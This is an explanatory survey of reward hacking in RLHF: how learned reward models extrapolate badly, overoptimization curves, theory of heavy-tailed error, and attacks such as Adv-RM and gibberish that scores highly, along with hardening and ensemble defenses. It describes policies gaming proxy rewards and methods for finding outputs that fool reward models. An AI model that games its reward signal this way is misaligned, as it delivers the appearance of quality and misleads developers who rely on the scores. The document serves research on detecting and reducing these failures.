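# Adversarial counterexamples to learned reward models: the "Abstract Rewards" problem and the evidence since 2016

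## The 2016 warning and how a learned reward works

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good another AI system's outputs are. Developers use reward models for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as making a summary faithful to its source. The reward model learns its scores from human judgments of a limited number of examples, and it can be badly wrong on outputs unlike those examples. Training then pushes the other system, called the policy, toward outputs that score highly. An adversarial counterexample to the reward model is a poor output, found by a search, that gets a high score. A policy that learns to produce such outputs is reward hacking, meaning that it gets high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

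*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an early warning of this problem in section 4, which lists "Abstract Rewards" as one of six sources of reward hacking. The paper argues that sophisticated reward functions will have to refer to abstract concepts, such as whether an agent has met a conceptual goal, and that neural networks may have to learn those concepts. These networks can be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples. More broadly, the paper argues, a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension".

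The broader claim applies even without specially constructed inputs. Suppose a reward model for summaries tracks accuracy and coverage well, but its score also rises with the number of proper names. Any process that maximizes the score will keep adding names, however well the model judges everything else. The maximum depends on the largest overestimate on any possible input, which a low average error does little to limit. The claim is conditional, however, and Amodei and colleagues offered no evidence that learned rewards do have such excessively high values. They also left "dimension" undefined, so it could mean a visible feature of the output or some direction in the network's internal representation.

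### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

The 2016 paper cited work on image classifiers to support its claim about counterexamples. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories, labelled one picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error, then moved each value by 0.007 in that direction. That step matches the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, so a person sees the same panda. GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of changes alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a faint picture of a gibbon.

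Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts n values by ε each, in the direction of the weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has about 150,000 values. With ε = 0.007 and every weight of size 0.01, the sum moves by 10.5. Random noise of the same strength typically moves it by about 0.03, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. Random sampling therefore rarely finds errors of this kind, but a search that follows the gradient finds them in one step. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same explanation to apply.

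### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later helped build learned rewards for language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divided the general approach into learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training a policy to optimize it.

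The feedback usually takes the form of comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that people's scores drifted as the policy's outputs changed. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labelers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. Their reward model was a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for post x and summary y. They fitted it with a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

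P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the chosen summary scores 2 points more than the rejected one, the model predicts the labeler's choice with probability 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen summary scores 2 points less, the probability is only 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this loss as the default for reward models that learn from pairwise preferences.

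The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to the score of every summary of a given post doesn't change the loss. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point themselves, and they set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behavior it leads to, and should not treat the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

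The loss also depends only on the outputs that labelers compared. Two reward models that agree on all of those have identical losses, even if their scores differ by 50 points on a string of gibberish that no labeler saw. For one task, Ziegler and colleagues fitted a reward model to 5,000 comparisons of four short text continuations each, or at most 20,000 continuations in total. Each was 24 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly 10^113 continuations of any one prompt. Almost every score the model can give is therefore extrapolation and depends on how the network generalizes. This may work well near the compared examples, but the comparisons don't directly check scores far from them.

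Leike and colleagues accepted that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs and do poorly outside their training distribution, but saw this as compatible with their working assumption that a model can learn a user's intentions to "sufficiently high accuracy". That accuracy depends on which outputs are measured. A reward model can be accurate on the outputs people compared and still be wrong about the outputs it scores highest, which are the ones optimization moves toward.

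### The training objective

Developers seldom maximize the learned score alone. The usual objective, given in this form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often the model as it stood before this stage of training:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the outputs y that the policy π produces for prompts x. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference policy π_ref:

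KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))], averaged over outputs drawn from π

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. A policy identical to the reference has a divergence of 0. A policy that always gives an answer the reference would give once in 1,000 tries has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats on one task and 10 on another. At 10 nats, a policy can always give an answer that the reference gives once in 22,000 tries. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat.

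Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in its own training. The second reason is a direct answer to the problem of extrapolation, but only a partial one, as the exact solution of the objective makes plain. The best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to

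π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1, with scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1 across the starting model's outputs. At that setting, each extra standard deviation of score multiplies an output's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. A mistaken bonus of two standard deviations multiplies it by nearly 500 million. The penalty discourages unusual outputs, but a large enough scoring error outweighs it. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum (Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after two million sampled continuations), so the formula describes the direction in which training pushes the model, not where a given run ends up. Experiments in which the true reward is known are needed to tell whether true quality falls along the way.

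### How far the analogy with classifiers goes

Reward models and image classifiers share the features that made the panda case possible. Both are networks trained on a finite sample of a huge space of possible inputs, and a directed search can find errors in both that random sampling would almost never find.

The two differ in the size of the change. The panda attack alters a given picture by amounts nobody can see, and most research on adversarial robustness has kept to similarly small changes. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, objected that real attackers are not restricted in this way. A malicious program has to get past the detector, but it doesn't have to look like a particular harmless program. Their co-authors included John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also co-written the 2016 paper. The objection also applies to a policy, which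 can produce any output.

For this reason, an experiment in an appendix by Goodfellow and colleagues is a closer parallel than the panda. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. For 98.35% of the images, the network gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those mistakes. This was partly due to the design, because the network had to divide its probability among ten digits and could not answer "none". When the researchers had it estimate each digit's probability separately, the rate fell only to 68%. They argued that models built largely from linear parts give more extreme answers the farther an input lies from the training data. If reward models behave the same way, some gibberish will score very well.

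Errors are harder to find and fix when the whole input can change. The altered panda picture differs so little from the original that it is certain to still show a panda, so a program can copy the old label across. No old label is guaranteed to fit a wholly new summary, so somebody has to read it and decide whether it is bad.

A learned reward can also be exploited without an attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that when a learned model supplies the training signal, training partly optimizes for exploiting that model. The "adversary" may simply be stochastic gradient descent, the routine procedure for adjusting a network's weights. In a table the essay labels subjective, training on a learned reward is rated "high" for the incentive to exploit and "medium" for the ability. The lower rating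 for ability seems fair. The panda attack used the classifier's gradients to alter individual pixels, whereas the usual RLHF procedure uses only the scores of outputs the policy has already produced, and the KL penalty discourages large changes to the policy. This search is weaker than the one that fooled GoogLeNet, but it runs for millions of samples.

### The remedies proposed in 2016

Amodei and colleagues offered ten approaches to reward hacking and described them as preliminary. Four bear directly on errors in a learned reward.

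Under "counterexample resistance", Amodei and colleagues pointed to existing defenses for classifiers. The main one is adversarial training, which finds inputs that fool the model and retrains it on them with the right labels. They thought the choice of architecture might also help, as might weight uncertainty, which means keeping a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights instead of a single one. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used adversarial training to cut a digit classifier's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still 81.4% confident, on average, in its remaining mistakes. Amodei and colleagues noted that counterexamples are only one form of reward hacking, so resisting them deals with only part of the problem. These defenses have also proved fragile in classifiers themselves. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine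 Learning*, a talk by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, a published defense with 92% accuracy on ordinary images drops to 5% under attack after Carlini changes one character of the attack code.

Another proposal was to combine several rewards by averaging them, taking the lowest, or taking some quantile. The gain depends on how independent their errors are. If a bad output has a 1 in 100 chance of fooling each of five reward models, and their errors are independent, it fools all five once in ten billion cases. If the same outputs fool all five, the figure stays at 1 in 100. Amodei and colleagues noted that some bad behaviors may affect all the reward functions in a correlated way. Evidence from classifiers was already discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve digit networks from different random starts and combined their answers. The group's error rate was 91.1% on adversarial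 images aimed at the whole group and 87.9% on images aimed at just one member.

Reward capping sets a maximum score. It is the most direct remedy for pathologically high values, since no output can gain from scoring above the cap. Amodei and colleagues expected it to stop strategies with a small chance of an enormous reward. It would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, because that earns only the ordinary reward for a clean room. They added that a designer might have to cap total reward rather than the reward at each step. That complication mostly disappears when the reward model scores a whole summary at once, as in the work of Stiennon and colleagues. But a reward model trained on comparisons has no absolute scale, so the designer has to decide which scores are implausibly high.

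The most ambitious idea was to make the reward function an agent too. Amodei and colleagues saw the trained system as a potentially powerful agent searching for ways to game a fixed reward function. A reward agent could respond by looking for situations that the system rates highly and a human rates low. It would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks, and they did not say how to ensure that. Ziegler and colleagues later used a milder, related approach, collecting new human comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retraining the reward model during the run. The FAR.AI essay accepts that such feedback helps, but warns that the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them.

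The ten approaches do not include a penalty on distance from a starting policy, the safeguard that became standard in RLHF. Amodei and colleagues did not report experiments on any of the ten. They suggested one experiment for reward hacking, a more realistic "delusion box", which is an environment where an agent can distort its own perceptions so that it appears to receive high reward. This would test whether an agent tampers with its perceptions, but it would not test for errors in a learned reward.

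## Theory and experiments in which the true reward is known

Video games come with a score that can serve as the true reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. The reward model learned from comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's score, which ruled out human error.

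The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept receiving comparisons. The new agents' predicted reward rose sharply while their game score collapsed. Agents whose reward model kept receiving comparisons still found exploits occasionally, but these did not last, because the behavior ranked poorly in the new comparisons.

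### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied this design to language models and made the measurement that most later work builds on. They replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), whose scores they defined as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs.

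They optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell. Gao and colleagues called this overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

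best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about n = 1,400. Getting back to zero would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, which is impractical. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much farther from where it started, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

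Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point, and they chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

Average scores change smoothly with n, but scores on a single prompt can jump. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. That answer came from ordinary sampling, and nobody designed it to fool the proxy.

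Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar hump-shaped curve for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They evaluated the policies with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score.

### What raises or lowers the peak

Larger reward models did less harm. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and b shrank as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every size, and only b fell. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas 8,000 different ones gave a clear improvement. Scaling up isn't always an option, however, because developers usually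 build reward models from language models that already needed extensive pretraining, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that the more accurate of two reward models is not always the safer one to train on. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model supplied the gold judgments. At every size, the reward models that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test set. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained on reward models that answered immediately reached a higher peak gold rating. One policy trained on a reasoning reward model climbed to a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501.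 The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Even so, the result is consistent with the problem of extrapolation, because a fixed test set measures accuracy on outputs that the policy soon stops producing.

The KL penalty, the standard safeguard in RLHF, did less than its usual justification suggests. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings.

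They also calculated what a developer could gain by refreshing the reward model with new labels during training. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that a and b stay the same. Each stage then adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the k stages together add

d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

The second term is the benefit of refreshing. It grows with the logarithm of k, so going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from two to four.

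In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested refreshing the proxy reward models over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, but by the fourth round they stayed positive at that distance. Most of the benefit came within three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

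The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and resetting the policy to its original state before each round. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, the average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth round. Those policies had already overoptimized before the reward model was replaced, and they rarely recovered. The Atari agents, by contrast, received new comparisons throughout training. Refreshing the reward model seems to work best before the policy has gone far wrong.

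### Why quality falls

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the downturn. Suppose that the proxy score is true quality plus noise, that the two are independent, and that both follow normal distributions. Measured from their averages, Gao and colleagues showed, the expected quality of an output with a given score is

score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real, so an output that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better. A higher score still always means higher expected quality, so this kind of noise never makes the curve turn down.

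Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the policy may keep lengthening its answers after extra words stop helping. This reading of the curves is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a KL penalty may give no protection. For any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget while its true quality is no better than the starting policy's.

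Suppose a learned reward is 1,000 points too high on 1 output in 10,000. A policy that raises the frequency of these outputs to 1% gains 9.9 points of average learned reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.036 nats, since the other 99% of its outputs are nearly unchanged. At 0.1 points per nat, the penalty is less than 0.004 points. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million continuations in a run, which at this rate would include about 200 of the faulty outputs, giving training many chances to find them.

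The general proof works the same way, by taking all outputs whose error exceeds some large value t and raising their total frequency to c/t. This adds about c to the average reward. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the inverse of those outputs' original frequency. If the errors have an exponential tail, that logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the divergence levels off at a fixed amount. If they have a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases. This makes the 2016 warning about "pathologically high values" more precise by showing that the danger depends on how large the errors are relative to how rare they are.

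The theorem establishes that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in practice when they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal. So did the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, although its scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also used a gradient-guided search for high-scoring strings. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points on average, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the chat model. The KL penalty works well against such strings, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that a stronger search might have found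 worse ones.

Light-tailed error alone does not guarantee that true quality will keep rising. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty lets quality rise without limit when the error is both light-tailed and independent of true quality. But they thought that real reward models probably violate independence. Gao and colleagues' experiments support this view, because true quality eventually fell when it should have kept rising if the errors were light-tailed and independent.

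When a reward model's error depends on quality, selecting for high scores can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model is exact except on outputs within one standard deviation of average, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. Almost every output scoring above 6 is then of middling quality with a large error, because only about one output in a billion has true quality that high. Selecting for ever higher scores never brings the average quality of the selected outputs above 1.

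Some kinds of dependence between quality and error don't have this effect. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed the two to be correlated but kept both normal. As long as quality varies more than the error does, selecting for higher scores still raises quality without limit. Expected quality in this model is a linear function of the score, so it can't rise and then fall, which would require the relationship to change at high scores. They also constructed a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and largest where quality is lowest, and there selection drives quality down to its minimum. Finding out which of these cases real reward models resemble requires more empirical evidence than the tail measurements alone.

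### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they proved that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across outputs, and p is the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and, in this model, give no information about the rest. If true rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of m outputs lies about σ·√(2·log m) above the mean. No training method can produce a reward model that does better than selecting that output. The KL budget K also limits the gain to σ·√(2K), and the smaller of the two limits applies. Ignoring constants,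 the attainable gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K).

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached. A linear function of √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in that peak when the labels were error-free, and about 95 to 96% when noise flipped about a third of them. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

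That growth is very slow. In the theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.4 and roughly doubles the KL budget worth using, from about 7 nats to 14 if p is close to 1. A million is beyond the range of the experiment, and Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They also added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the benefit may come from a greater variety of prompts. The result is still discouraging for a developer who hopes to get rid of scoring errors by collecting more labels of the same kind. The bound doesn't cover adaptive collection, in which each new comparison depends on what the policy has learned to do, as in the Atari experiments.

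### The limits of a gold reward

Outside the Atari games, the "true" reward in all these experiments is another neural network. In the riddle about holes and water, the answer the proxy scored highest at n = 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, a higher score than it gave "A sponge". Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that agreed with readers' votes on 79% of human-written story pairs, but they did not establish how well it agrees with people about the output of a heavily optimized policy.

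The direction of the resulting bias is hard to know. Gao and colleagues built their gold model and proxies from the same family of language models, which may share errors. An answer that both score too highly counts as a real improvement, so the measured harm would be too small. But a gold model can also give low scores to unusual outputs that people would like, which would make the harm look too large. Aouad and colleagues made shared errors less likely by taking their gold model and proxies from different families. None of these designs captures the gap between what labelers choose and what they actually want.

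Gao and colleagues also used weak policies, GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimization, but it reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence and exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues judged that neither policy could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that could.

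## Deliberate attacks on reward models and attempts to harden them

The policies in the gold-reward experiments found scoring errors as a by-product of ordinary training. Other researchers have trained policies specifically to find such errors. These attacks can prove that a poor output with a high score exists, but they can't show how often ordinary training would reach it, because ordinary training starts from sensible text and usually penalizes moving away from it.

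### Training a policy to fool a reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, developed Adv-RM, a method that attacks a reward model and then uses the results to repair it. To recognize poor responses without paying people to read them, Adv-RM relies on a second reward model. It trains an 8-billion-parameter language model to write responses that the target scores highly and the second model scores low. When the target scores a response above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the attacker's reward is

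target's score − λ · second model's score

with both scores on a common scale and λ between 8 and 12. Any other response earns the attacker much less.

An attack succeeds if the target reward model prefers the adversarial response to another response and a judge prefers the other one. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three models that score highly on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models' accuracy. For comparison, they trained policies on each target in the ordinary way, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

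| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from only 50 responses per method, but the gap between the attack and ordinary training is large. The gap was even larger in an experiment that used a gold reward model and a stricter test, which required a gold score far below that of ordinary responses. In that experiment, the attack succeeded on every test prompt and ordinary training succeeded on about 1%. The overtrained policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

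Llama 405B's 24% probably reflects the judge more than the target, since most responses of the same kind did not fool people. Bukharin and colleagues note that adversarial examples may fool language-model judges too. Both the judge and the target derive from Meta's Llama models, so they may share some errors.

Adv-RM found a different flaw in each model it targeted. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to responses without punctuation. Responses that fooled one Nemotron model did not fool the other. This is partly a result of the attack's design, because Adv-RM can't find errors that both of its reward models share, and the smaller Nemotron model served as the second model in the attack on the larger one.

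To repair the target reward model, Bukharin and colleagues labeled each adversarial response as rejected and paired it with an ordinary response that the target scored above average. No person checked these labels, so they depend on the second model being right. For this reason, they kept only responses on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. In the gold-reward experiment, disagreement barely correlated with the gold score for ordinary responses (−0.05) but correlated strongly for adversarial ones (−0.70). They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack stopped working. Using more adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another.

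They tested the repair on their own 8-billion-parameter reward models, not on the three targets in the table. Policies trained on the hardened models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps, but in the gold-reward experiment the best policy was only slightly better than before. So the main benefit is more margin for error for developers who can't tell exactly when quality peaks. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF.

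### Gibberish with very high scores

Adv-RM's attacker produces mostly readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) dropped the readability restriction and attacked an open reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Across 100 prompts, the gibberish scored +43.78 on average, while answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 scored +17.48 and random tokens −3.42. All 800 gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 26.3 points corresponds to odds of more than 250 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. The attack also succeeded against a reward model built on a different language model, Qwen.

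Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier classified most images of plain noise with high confidence, but this reward model gives random tokens low scores. The attacker's outputs averaged −18.15 before it began learning from the scores. Extreme errors were therefore rare among random strings, but a search using only the scores could still find them.

Zhang and colleagues' result shows that a reward model can have enormous errors that neither random sampling nor a weak search would reveal. Kwa and colleagues studied different reward models, but this result makes their failure to find such errors less reassuring.

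Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't show that the error is heavy-tailed in the sense of Kwa and colleagues' theorem, which depends on how often the starting policy would produce the faulty outputs. The search had no KL penalty, so nothing kept it close to ordinary text. Suppose a chat model gives each token of a 2,000-token gibberish response a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always wrote this response would have a KL divergence of about 13,800 nats from the chat model, and a penalty of only 0.002 points per nat would cancel a gain of 26 points. Ordinary training would also almost never sample such a response. The "pathologically high values" of the 2016 warning do exist in a leading reward model, but a policy that stays near normal language seems unable to reach these particular ones.

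### Whether hardening transfers between attacks

A reward model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, using reward models with 3 billion parameters. They took responses that RewardBench 2 marks as worse and edited them for up to 512 rounds, stopping if the reward model scored the edited response above the one marked as better. Simple edits inserted, deleted or swapped characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps used the reward model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, much like the panda attack. Plausible word swaps used replacements suggested by a language model that fills in blanks.

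| Attack | No hardening | Hardened on simple edits | Hardened on gradient-guided swaps | Combined hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93% | 67% | 74% | 63% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95% | 88% | 68% | 65% |
| Plausible word swaps | 99% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

The combined method also trained on inserted sentences and on small changes to the network's internal representation of each token. Hardening against simple edits gave some protection against gradient-guided swaps, and vice versa, but no method gave much protection against plausible word swaps. Those attacks became slower, taking an average of 83 rounds instead of 49. The success rates may overstate the problem, because no reader checked the edited responses and some word swaps may have improved them. Even so, Tamber and colleagues concluded that no method was perfectly robust to any of the attacks.

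They then trained 8-billion-parameter policies on hardened and ordinary reward models. A language-model judge preferred the policy from the hardened model in 46% of comparisons and the other policy in 40 to 43%, depending on the KL penalty. The margin is small but statistically significant, and the preferred policies also stayed closer to the starting model. Accuracy on standard tests would not have predicted this, since the smaller hardened model averaged 62.9% and its ordinary counterpart 63.3%. The top-ranked model that failed on gibberish shows a more extreme mismatch between accuracy and robustness.

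### Combining several reward models

Suppose five reward models score a bad response 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. The average is 2 and the minimum is −2. Subtracting half the variance from the average, to penalize disagreement, gives 0. But if all five models score the response 3, all three methods give 3.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared the three rules in 2023, using a gold reward and five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. To imitate disagreement among human labelers, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimization, while the plain average did not. Under reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it fully. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably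 lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On one summarization task, outputs chosen by the ensemble with different pretraining beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning and 85% for a single reward model.

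Yet policies trained on the varied ensembles still exploited errors that all the members shared. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses were lists. After the policy was trained on the ensemble, roughly half of its responses were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. News summaries rewarded for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but poorly far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

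Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the arithmetic. Write each model's error as a shared part c plus an individual part u, with all parts independent. For J models:

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

If the shared error c and the independent error u each have a variance of 0.5, a single model's error has a variance of 1. Averaging five models lowers it to 0.6, and averaging a hundred lowers it only to 0.505. Disagreement between the models doesn't depend on c, so a penalty on disagreement can't discourage a shared error. Comparing the models with one another can't reveal it either, because every score would be unchanged if the response were one point better and every model's error one point lower.

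In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four language-model evaluators reduced error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. The true figure may be higher, because the test measured errors against another learned model, and noise in that model looks like error the evaluators share. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, averaging the scores of five evaluators selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than using one. Five other rules, including taking the minimum score and penalizing disagreement, did no better than averaging, within the margin of error. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed modest differences.

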